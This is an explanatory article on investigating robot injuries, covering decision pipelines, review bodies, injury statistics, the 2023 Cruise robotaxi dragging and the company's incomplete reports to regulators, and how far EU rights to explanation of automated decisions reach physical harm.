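# Auditing Robot Decisions and Intervening After a Robot Injures Someone

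## What audit, redress and intervention mean when a robot causes injury

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves or acts in them under software control. Examples include factory arms, driverless taxis, delivery robots, humanoids, care robots in people's homes, and wearable exoskeletons. When a robot injures someone, people have to find out what it did and why, keep it from doing further harm, correct other robots that run the same software, and put things right for the injured person. Many of the terms for these tasks, especially "audit" and "redress", developed around decisions made in offices and apply only partly to moving machines.

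Robots have been injuring workers for decades. In the first robot-related death in the United States, at a car plant in 1979, a parts-retrieval arm struck a man and kept working, and nobody found him for 30 minutes, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Factories responded with cages, training and strict procedures. These protections do not transfer to kitchens or pavements. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) expected accidents to be more likely per robot among machines that work near children, older people and untrained passers-by, in surroundings that nobody has arranged for robots. Such machines are now on sale. *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook* (Ingold, 2026) describes the company Figure AI testing a humanoid in homes in late 2025 and another company, Unitree, selling one for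 $4,900.

### From sensor to movement

Winfield and colleagues write that, at the most abstract level, every intelligent robot has sensors, a process that makes decisions from the sensor data, and actuators, which are the motors and other parts that move it. Engineers usually divide the decision process further. In a driverless car near a school, perception software turns camera images and laser readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a parked van and a child on the pavement. Prediction software estimates where each will be over the next few seconds. Planning software picks a path and a speed, and control software converts the plan into braking force and steering angle. The cycle repeats many times a second.

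A simpler machine skips some of this. Grieman, in *We need to investigate when robots cause accidents*, compares two robot vacuums, one that turns in a random direction whenever it bumps into something and one that maps the room and plans its way back to the charger.

An injury can begin anywhere in this chain, and the same outcome can have different causes. Suppose a care robot does not react when its user falls and calls out. Grieman points out that a loud fan may have drowned out the call, or that the robot may have picked up the voice but misinterpreted the words. The harm to the user is the same in both cases, but the repair depends on the cause, which is why Grieman wants investigators to know which input the robot acted on.

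How the behaviour got into the machine also matters. A programmer can write it as a rule. The driverless forklifts at a water-bottling company in Washington State were programmed to stop when their sensors detected an obstacle and resume when it was gone. In 2015 a worker heard a forklift's alarm and, investigators believe, pulled away a piece of plastic caught on the forks without first pressing the emergency stop. He was probably bending under the raised forks, outside the sensors' view. The path was now clear, so the forklift resumed, and the forks came down on him. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues) can explain the case in a few paragraphs because anyone can see what the rule was, that the machine followed it, and where it fell short. Engineers use the term functional insufficiency for a harmful limit of a system that works as designed, with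 no broken part or coding error. The forklift is nearly a pure case, but the manufacturer did require use of the emergency stop, so the employer's procedures were also at issue.

A learned policy, by contrast, is the part of a robot's software that turns sensor readings into actions and that developers train rather than write rule by rule. They run the software through a very large number of examples or trial runs and adjust its internal numbers until it does well enough in tests. None of those numbers corresponds to a rule about when to resume moving, so an investigator can run the policy again and observe its output but cannot read it like the forklift's rule. Many robots combine the two, with learned perception feeding a hand-written stopping rule, so a reviewer may first have to work out which kind of software controlled the movement that caused the harm.

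### Four terms

An audit is an examination, by someone other than those who made the decision, of what a system did and whether it met a stated standard. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Five days later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an evaluation. According to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*, the agency is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school. This evaluation is an audit because an outside body is checking the car's behavior in a particular event against a standard of conduct. Audits can also take place before any injury. *Towards Moral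 Autonomous Systems* (2017) distinguishes certifying a robot against standards from investigating an accident, and argues that people doing either job need to see how the robot makes decisions.

A system is auditable if its records, access rules and design let an outsider examine its decisions. An event recorder, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, helps make a robot auditable. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues drafted an open standard for such recorders in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). Even a robot that records everything is barely auditable if only its maker can decode the records.

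Redress is what the injured person is owed afterwards, such as an explanation, a correction, an apology or compensation. The most routine form is workers' compensation. In Ohio, when a robot injures a worker, the state insurer pays for medical treatment and replaces part of the worker's wages if they miss eight or more days of work.

Intervention is human action that changes what a robot, or a fleet of robots, does next. After the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo employee in Novi, Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Only the instruction to the car was an intervention, because the call was made to help the child and did not change what the car did. The industry calls this kind of intervention remote assistance, in which staff at a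 distance can see through a robot's sensors and advise or command it. Interventions can also cover thousands of machines at once. In December 2025, during an inquiry into how its cars behaved around school buses in Austin, Texas, Waymo notified the regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles, the NTSB notes.

In practice, audit, redress and intervention do not always happen together. A remote operator can stop a robot without knowing why it misbehaved. An insurer can pay a claim without an audit, and Ohio's records suggest that this is common. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) worked from claim narratives of one to three sentences. In 55% of cases, they could not tell from the narrative whether the robot had been in a cage.

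### Who reviews an injury, and with what powers

At least four kinds of review can follow a single injury.

| Review | Who runs it | What they ask | What they may demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | An independent investigating body | What happened, why, and how to prevent it | Records and testimony, by subpoena or by consent depending on the body |
| Regulatory audit | The agency that oversees the product or workplace | Whether the robot is defective or someone broke a rule | Compulsory reports and data; correction of the product |
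| Lawsuit | A court, at the injured person's request | Who is liable, and for how much | Documents and testimony under court rules; payment |
| Explanation to the injured person | Usually the maker or operator | Why this happened to me | Often nothing that the law guarantees |

A safety investigation deliberately assigns no blame. Winfield and colleagues describe how aviation keeps it separate from any inquiry into liability. Investigators may use what they collect only for safety purposes, so that staff can speak openly about what went wrong. The company whose machine caused the harm usually takes part. In the Santa Monica case, the NTSB lists the local police department and Waymo as the two parties to its investigation, which is intended to produce safety recommendations. Some investigators have much weaker powers. The programme that looked into the forklift death relies on voluntary and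 anonymous investigations, which may help people talk but let an employer refuse.

Regulators can compel companies to report incidents. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required reports of certain crashes that involve automated driving, and the agency reserves the right to take enforcement action over reports that are late, incomplete or untruthful. According to NHTSA's opening notice on the Santa Monica collision, Waymo told the agency about it the same day and filed the required report on January 28. NHTSA investigates under its authority over safety defects, and an investigation can end in a recall.

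The injured person has to bring the lawsuit and prove the case. A product-liability litigator writing on Mondaq describes three theories American plaintiffs can use: the design was defective, the particular unit was defective, or the maker failed to warn. All three apply to home robots, but in the litigator's view none fits well, because the "design" of a humanoid that learns keeps changing. That probably overstates the difficulty for many products. A learned policy often stays fixed between the maker's updates, so a court can examine the version involved if someone kept a copy.

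An injured person or their family often wants an explanation first, but this is the part of redress with the fewest established procedures. Companies tend to offer a public statement instead. After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo said, according to Insurance Journal, that its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, whereas a fully attentive human driver, as modeled, would have hit the child at about 14. Even if these figures are right, the comparison starts from the situation the car was already in, and the regulator is largely asking whether a car should have approached a school that way at drop-off time. A faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the action and is not merely plausible, would have to cover the choice of speed as well as the braking.

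### The care robot that never raised the alarm

Winfield and colleagues wrote a fictional case to show what a proper investigation would involve. Rose, an elderly woman, lives in a retirement complex with a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and is supposed to call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the kitchen floor. The robot has not called anyone, and the paramedics notice it moving about the flat, apparently without purpose.

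Rose recovers, and her family want to know whether the robot caused the fall, whether it made matters worse, and why it stayed silent. According to the paper, in 2020 they would have depended entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill for answers, and the manufacturer might not have had the means to find them.

In the story an investigating team does find one. It interviews Rose, the neighbour, a paramedic, the manager of the complex and the cleaner, and it extracts the last 24 hours of data from the robot's recorder. Rose had climbed on a chair to reach a high cupboard and slipped; the robot had no part in that. The team treats the missing alarm as a second accident with its own causes. The robot could have picked up the fall in four ways:

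- By hearing her. She was too weak to call out over more than about two metres, and the robot was further away.
- Through its own sensors. The cleaner wiped the robot down with disinfectant every week, on the complex's instructions, and this had almost certainly damaged them.
- Through the sensors around the flat. Their data reached the robot by way of a wireless hub, and the connection kept dropping.
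- Through her alarm bracelet. She had forgotten to put it on, and it too worked through the hub.

Even if the robot had heard Rose or sensed her fall, it could not have raised the alarm, because the call for help also depended on the hub. The robot had detected the lost connection and announced it aloud to Rose several times, but she most likely did not understand the problem.

The recorder had no entry for the fall because it stores what the robot senses, and sensing was one of the things that had failed. The team therefore needed the cleaner's account of the disinfectant and the paramedic's account of the wandering to interpret the data.

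Each party needs something different from the findings. The family learn that the robot did not cause the fall but failed at one of its main safeguarding functions. The maker needs to know which weaknesses exist in every other unit it has sold. Most of the team's recommendations are for the maker, which should fit a backup link over the mobile network, send connection faults to a maintenance engineer instead of the user, improve the microphones and have the robot remind Rose each day about the bracelet. Others would have to make the remaining fixes, such as enabling the hub to place an emergency call directly and changing the cleaning routine. In England the authorities would be the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care, and the Health and Safety Executive, which covers workplaces. They would want to know whether other residents are exposed to the same failure and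 whether anyone neglected a duty. Winfield and colleagues doubt that either body has the expertise to investigate a robot. Responsibility is spread over a robot, a hub and a cleaning instruction, and the team's report does not settle who, if anyone, owes Rose money.

It is also a fairly easy case, because each cause the team found is a part somebody can replace or a practice somebody can change. If every sensor and link had worked, but a learned policy had classified a woman lying on the floor as resting, the team would have had far fewer specific faults to identify.

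### How often robots injure people

Nobody knows precisely how often robots injure people. The largest set of injury claims comes from Ohio, where Suresh and colleagues found 1,076 robot-related claims over 20 years, with total costs of about $8.3 million. Most were minor, and 85% involved only medical treatment or at most a week off work. Six cases of permanent total disability made up about half the cost. Fixed robots accounted for 87% of the claims and mobile robots for 6%, so the data represent factories in the recent past better than streets and homes in 2026.

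"Robot-related" is also a broad category. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, which includes straining one's back while lifting robot parts, and at least 19% involved a robot that had no power at the time. In other respects the figure is too low, because the state insurer covers only roughly two-thirds of Ohio's workers and does not cover most of the very large employers, and some injured people never file. Yearly claims fell by 51% over the period. Suresh and colleagues think better safety standards may have helped, but they could not calculate a rate without a reliable count of employees.

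Deaths are also hard to count. Layne found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the United States from 1992 to 2017 by searching official narratives for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and believes this missed some. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace*, the overview page of the US institute for occupational safety research, still gives this figure, though it is now historical. An earlier count from the same institute, which Winfield and colleagues quote, had 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015. It includes more deaths over a shorter period, which suggests that the two counts defined "robot-related" differently. US injury statistics had no separate code for robots in those years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced one for "autonomous or robotic system failure" with the data for 2023.

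Other counts are each limited to one country or one type of robot. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 accidents in the severe-injury reports that US employers filed between 2015 and 2022. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, over 95% of them in manufacturing. For surgical robots, Winfield and colleagues cite 1,391 patient injuries and 144 deaths in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2000 and 2013, against more than 1.75 million procedures. Those machines are more than a decade old, and the robot may not have caused every reported injury.

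Road vehicles have the best records because crash reporting is compulsory. Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, analysed 1,493 US crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which automated driving had been on within the previous 30 seconds, and warned that the figures support no claim about safety. In a letter to the regulator about renewing the order that requires these reports, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety called it the only national crash-reporting requirement for such vehicles. Consumer Reports (2026) warned that a crash can still go unreported because of how a manufacturer chooses to access its vehicles' data.

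Outside workplaces, hospitals and roads, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. A private register, The Machine Record, collects incidents with commercial robots, but it depends on what others have published. Its entry on a death in 2018, *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, is based on a single document from the workplace regulator. Winfield and colleagues knew that a security robot had bruised a child's leg in a shopping mall only because a national newspaper covered it. In June 2026, Kowal (2026) used a video as the source for *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, about a humanoid that had accidentally kicked a child during a martial-arts show in China.

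## One injury examined in full: the San Francisco robotaxi accident of October 2023

One robot injury has an unusually full public record. On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a woman whom another car had just struck. It stopped, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM) that had been selling driverless rides in the city since June 2022.

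Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, to examine what the company knew and what it told the authorities, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to look for the technical causes of the accident. Cruise (2024) released both reports in one document, with large parts of Exponent's blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the two reports' timelines and drew the safety lessons that neither firm's assignment covered. Times below count from the moment the taxi first touched the woman.

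### The ten seconds before the impact

The taxi, a modified Chevrolet Bolt with nobody aboard, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off across Market Street. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane in 2.6 seconds and entered the Nissan's lane, where she stopped because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

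The taxi's software had been tracking her for half a minute and had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The taxi still accelerated the whole time she was in its lane, gaining about 8 miles per hour, because a learned prediction model forecast that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The forecast was right, but Koopman considers it a risky reason to speed up, since a faster car has less time to react to a surprise. Speeding up may also have broken California's rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks.

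About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan began to conflict. Exponent found that the planning software checked both paths against the taxi's own route but did not check whether the Nissan might hit her. The Nissan hit her without braking. She tumbled over its hood and roof and fell into the taxi's lane, and the Nissan's driver fled.

The software repeatedly lost track of her as she tumbled. It eventually braked because it detected an unidentified object in the road ahead.

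| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk; the taxi is moving at about 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane; the taxi is at about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; the taxi is at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands about 21.5 feet ahead of the taxi, the last moment, by Exponent's calculation, at which braking could have prevented contact |
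| −0.25 | The taxi, now at 19.1 mph, starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The taxi's front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves again, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff connect to the taxi |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, with the woman still underneath |

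### Why the taxi moved again

When a Cruise taxi detected a collision, its software estimated the collision's severity, based partly on what the taxi had hit and which side of the taxi had hit it, and then chose a response. In the more severe cases, the taxi made an emergency stop. In others, it pulled over to the outermost lane to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that an automated vehicle is designed to reach when it cannot continue. Despite its name, this is not necessarily the safest state.

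The software chose to pull over because it misjudged where the woman was. To locate an impact, it looked up the object's tracked position just before contact. By then the taxi's laser sensors could detect almost nothing of her except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the taxi when she was in front of it and recorded a side impact. Exponent found that the failure to recognise the woman did not affect the choice, because after a collision the software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a possible person.

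The taxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should have had nowhere further to pull over. But the edge of that lane was mislabeled in its digital map, and the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. Koopman points out that maps will always contain some errors, so a system that moves a car after a crash has to tolerate them.

The taxi's sensors recorded several signs that someone was underneath. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The anti-lock brakes had activated when the front wheel went over her, and two seconds into the pullover that wheel spun because her body was resisting the taxi's motion. The software did not combine these signs to detect that a person was underneath. The taxi eventually stopped because her legs had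 made one rear wheel turn out of step with the others, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability. Otherwise it might have continued driving for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over.

Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed. The case is largely what Koopman calls a functional insufficiency, because the design did not account for a person under the car. The exception is the map label, which was wrong. Cruise later described the same post-crash behavior as a defect in its recall filing, so Exponent's finding means only that nothing had malfunctioned.

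Exponent also compared the taxi with human drivers. It concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an alert one would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman objects that Exponent's standard shifts. In some passages Exponent treats the taxi as a highly capable machine that can safely accelerate towards a pedestrian, and in others as an immature one that nobody could expect to keep track of a pedestrian during a crash. Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect such tracking. Koopman argues that developers' sense of which situations are reasonable cannot replace methodical safety engineering.

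### What the remote staff saw

Cruise's remote assistance staff were contractors in Arizona, and they did not watch each taxi continuously. After the collision, the taxi sent them a three-second clip, and within five seconds they were receiving video and sound from the taxi, apparently with a slight delay. A Cruise employee interviewed them the following week. According to the notes, one operator saw the woman "flung onto hood" and could see and hear the bumps, and another saw that the taxi was already pulling over.

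The operators could not have prevented the movement, because the taxi set off a twentieth of a second after stopping and its software did not need anyone's approval. Even if an operator had ordered it to stop as soon as the connection opened, that could only have shortened the dragging. Koopman argues that a taxi that has hit something that may be a person should wait briefly for a human, even if it blocks traffic. He suspects that Cruise's designers were reacting to public anger over earlier incidents of its taxis stalling and blocking streets, but this is conjecture.

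A safety driver in the taxi could have stopped the dragging and called for help. Koopman thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, given how often its taxis had already got in the way of emergency crews.

There is no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services that night. A bystander called them about two minutes after the impact. Emergency crews were there by the eighth minute and used the taxi's communication link to tell the remote staff not to move it. Firefighters then lifted the taxi with heavy rescue tools. Koopman concludes that remote staff should alert the emergency services as soon as they have any reason to think someone is hurt.

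### What Cruise's leaders knew by morning

The remote staff described the event as a minor collision, and Cruise's incident team at first graded it as one. Two hours after the impact, the team raised it to the highest grade. By midnight the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had joined an online "war room" that more than 200 employees passed through over the next day. Early news stories had blamed the taxi and left out the Nissan, and according to Quinn Emanuel, the group concentrated almost exclusively on correcting those stories. Cruise had a written procedure for such a crisis, but one employee said the team abandoned it as "too manually intensive".

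Cruise's records and contractors could already have told the group about the dragging:

- A contractor at the scene had seen blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the taxi stopped, and had photographed the trail. The pictures reached the company's database by 2:23 a.m.
- The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system sent no notice until it had processed all the taxi's other data, at 6:28.
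- The remote operators had watched the taxi move. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that the company spoke to them about it until its later internal review.

At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity worked out from the remote assistance data that the taxi had moved one or two car lengths with the woman trapped beneath it. He posted this in the war room's chat channel, which then had 77 members. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. meeting where it was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. To close such gaps, Koopman proposes a scripted handover, in which remote staff log what they saw and report any injury to the incident team at once.

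That afternoon the engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. Koopman believes a pause would also have given the company more credibility with regulators.

### How the regulators missed the dragging

For its meetings with officials on October 3, Cruise planned to play the full video and answer questions. It did not plan to bring up the dragging unprompted, although this appears as the "biggest issue" in notes from the preparation for the NHTSA meeting. The engineer who had discovered the dragging played the video each time from a home computer with a poor internet connection.

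At the meeting with NHTSA, the video kept freezing or going blank. At least two attendees recalled that the engineer paused it at a point after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Someone also remarked that the last thing anyone would want is to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. The remark was probably about the rescue, but nobody from Cruise added that the taxi had itself moved with the pedestrian underneath. Some of the Cruise attendees later worried that the regulators had left with the wrong impression.

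NHTSA received the full video at 1:40 p.m. About an hour later, Cruise filed its mandatory written report, which omitted the dragging even though the agency requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had written the report. Koopman notes that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had both approved a draft that did not mention it. In the ten-day follow-up, Cruise said there was nothing to update.

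Accounts conflict about what Cruise showed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, at their meeting. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage shown to the department ended at the taxi's first stop, and that the department learned of the second movement only from another agency. Most of the Cruise staff who were there told Quinn Emanuel that the department had seen the full video, with glitches, but one agreed with the department. A forensic check of the engineer's computer did not resolve the conflict. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably shown the full video, but considered the dispute beside the point because nobody at Cruise had told the department about the second movement in words.

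A meeting later that day suggests how an uninterrupted showing might have gone. City transport, police and fire officials saw the video without technical trouble, had it replayed several times, and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Cruise's staff confirmed that it was. One employee, also seeing the video for the first time, described the moment as a "jolt of lightning".

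Cruise gave journalists less information than it gave officials. It showed them a clip that ended at the point of impact and told them the taxi had come to a complete stop immediately afterwards. The communications team did not know this was wrong when it drafted the line after midnight, but it kept using the line into the afternoon, after senior leaders had discussed the dragging and decided not to amend the public statement. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, considers this the undeniably egregious part and argues that at some point it became intentional. Forbes published the first public report of the dragging on October 6, citing a local politician.

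### Suspension, recall and penalties

On October 24 the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise then paused its driverless service in every city, and in early November it recalled the software of 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA that with the new version the taxi would have remained stationary on October 2. At about the same time, after GM had pressed for completeness, Cruise disclosed in its third report to the agency that the taxi had pulled the woman forward, which its earlier reports had omitted.

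Three financial penalties followed, all for what Cruise had reported or failed to report:

- The state utilities commission, which licenses paid rides, collected $112,500. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the CPUC, as the commission is known, had asked why it should not pay more. Claims Journal (2024) gives the final sum as the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information.
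- Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise had to pay $1.5 million. A review of its earlier crash reports also led it to amend four of them.
- In November 2024 Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms. It admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

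The last admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead regulators. The firm had relied heavily on the attempts to play the video, but the criminal charge concerned the written report.

The injured woman received far more money than the authorities did. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) puts her settlement at $8 million.

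Vogt resigned, ten other employees involved in the briefings left, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%. Koopman argues that the company's failure to disclose the dragging, more than the accident itself, was the main reason it had to shut the service down.

By January 2025 Cruise had stopped doing business. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) gives this and the recall as the reasons for closing the agency's investigation into whether the taxis were cautious enough around pedestrians. The agency counted 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries, but it made no general finding on caution.

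### The limits of an inquiry the company paid for

No independent body carried out a full safety investigation, and SFist reports that state regulators rejected calls for one. Much of the public account therefore depends on the two reports Cruise commissioned. Quinn Emanuel represented Cruise and GM jointly. Smith observes that the firm quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's, although GM had urged Cruise to correct its reporting.

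Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It did not interview the injured woman or the regulators whose recollections it was weighing. Cruise's layoffs in December also left the firm unable to interview some witnesses. After the firm learned of the two remote operators who had described the bumps and the pullover, one declined to talk and the other did not reply, so a colleague's notes are the only record of what they saw.

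Exponent inspected the taxi and went through its recordings frame by frame, but it depended on Cruise for the data and could not guarantee that they were complete. It also lacked the time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

Neither firm assessed Cruise's safety engineering. Exponent could explain why the software chose a pullover, but it did not examine whether a driverless car should move by itself after hitting what might be a person, or how Cruise had concluded that this was safe. Exponent reviewed Cruise's documents on the purpose of the pullover and where the taxi could make one, but Cruise blacked out the details. Cruise even hid the number of exterior cameras on the car, which Smith took as a sign that the company was still deciding for itself what the public deserved to know.

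Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present the facts as favorably to Cruise as possible. That caution matters most for judgments, such as the finding on intent. The second-by-second timings deserve more confidence because they come largely from the taxi's own recordings and many of them are unfavorable to Cruise.

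## The right to challenge an automated decision, and how far it covers physical injury

After the San Francisco accident, regulators could demand reports from Cruise, and the injured woman had a claim for money, which she settled. European law also lets people, in some cases, demand an explanation of a company's automated decision and have a person reconsider it. Lawmakers had decisions such as a refused loan in mind, and the right works much better when a robot refuses someone entry than when it knocks someone down.

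### How a challenge to a refused loan works

Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan application. A full challenge has four steps:

1. Notice: the bank tells the applicant that it has refused the loan and that software made the decision.
2. Explanation: it gives the reason, such as a missed credit card payment.
3. Review: the applicant replies that the payment was on time, and an employee with the power to change the result looks at the case again.
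4. Correction: the bank fixes its record and, if the corrected record supports it, grants the loan.

An applicant who does not know the reason for a refusal cannot show that it is wrong. According to a business manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or take legal action.

In *Transparent, Explainable, and Accountable AI for Robotics*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) trace parts of this model to the 1970s. They note that two American credit laws entitle consumers to the reasons for an adverse decision, including one based on an automated score.

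### What the GDPR guarantees

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, provides for all four steps, but only for certain decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask whether a company makes such decisions about them and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

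Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice, both about credit scores, have strengthened these rights. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. The agency explained its scoring only in outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender would be unable to. The same problem could arise when one company operates a robot and another trained its software.

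In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues had expected that companies would only have to give a general, easily understood overview of how a system works, which is probably no longer sufficient.

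The wording of Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed moving away from the present structure, a prohibition with limited exceptions, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states dropped the idea. The states agreed their position on the wider package on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing text applies until those negotiations finish.

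### Whether a robot's movement counts as an automated decision

Wachter and colleagues saw two obstacles to applying the GDPR to robots. One is that its safeguards cover only decisions that are "solely" automated. Companies are reluctant to remove people entirely from high-risk activities such as transport, so a robot's decision may not qualify. Keeping a human involved could then make the robot less accountable.

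The right covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, but this is a smaller obstacle than it looks, at least for fast movements. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, token human involvement does not count, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) uses a scale, developed for weapons, that helps to draw the line. At one level, a program selects a target and a human must approve the attack. At the next, the program acts by itself while a human supervises and can override it. Cruise's taxis were closer to the supervised level, and the second movement in San Francisco began too soon for anyone to override it. The obstacle remains in full when a robot waits for an operator to approve a manoeuvre, because the decision may then not be "solely" automated.

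The other obstacle is that the GDPR does not define a "significant" effect and gives only two examples, online credit applications and online recruitment. A serious injury would surely qualify. It is now harder to establish what counts as a "decision". The Court read the word broadly in SCHUFA, so a lawyer could argue that a steering command is a decision too, but both judgments concern scores that a company calculated about a named individual. If Article 22 applied literally to steering, a robotaxi company would also need a specific law to authorise every automated choice about whether to brake for pedestrians, because they have no contract with the company and have not given consent. Courts will probably avoid that odd result by reading "decision" more narrowly.

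### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains its own right to an explanation. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the official text as amended in July 2026, people can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The article mentions adverse effects on health and safety, which sounds promising for injured people, but its conditions are narrow:

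- The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must have taken a decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The decision must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.
- The system must be on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, education, policing and biometric identification.
- No other EU law may already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, concludes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

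One Annex III entry concerns physical safety. It covers AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, including road traffic management, but Article 86 expressly excludes that entry.

Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for a law firm, describe two ways an AI system becomes high-risk. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III. The second is to be a product covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, when that product needs an outside assessment. Most robots become high-risk in the second way, but Article 86 covers only the first. It therefore never covered a factory arm or a home humanoid that counts as high-risk only because it is dangerous machinery.

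The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the EU's machinery regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B. This put machinery even further outside the scope of Article 86, because only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products and Article 86 is not one of them. Motor vehicles were in Section B from the start.

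| Robot | Place in the AI Act | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm or home humanoid regulated as machinery | Annex I, Section B | Does not apply |
| Driverless taxi | Annex I, Section B | Does not apply |
| Exoskeleton regulated as a medical device | Annex I, Section A | Does not apply |
| Patrol robot that identifies passers-by by their faces | Annex III for the face recognition | Should apply to decisions based on the identification |

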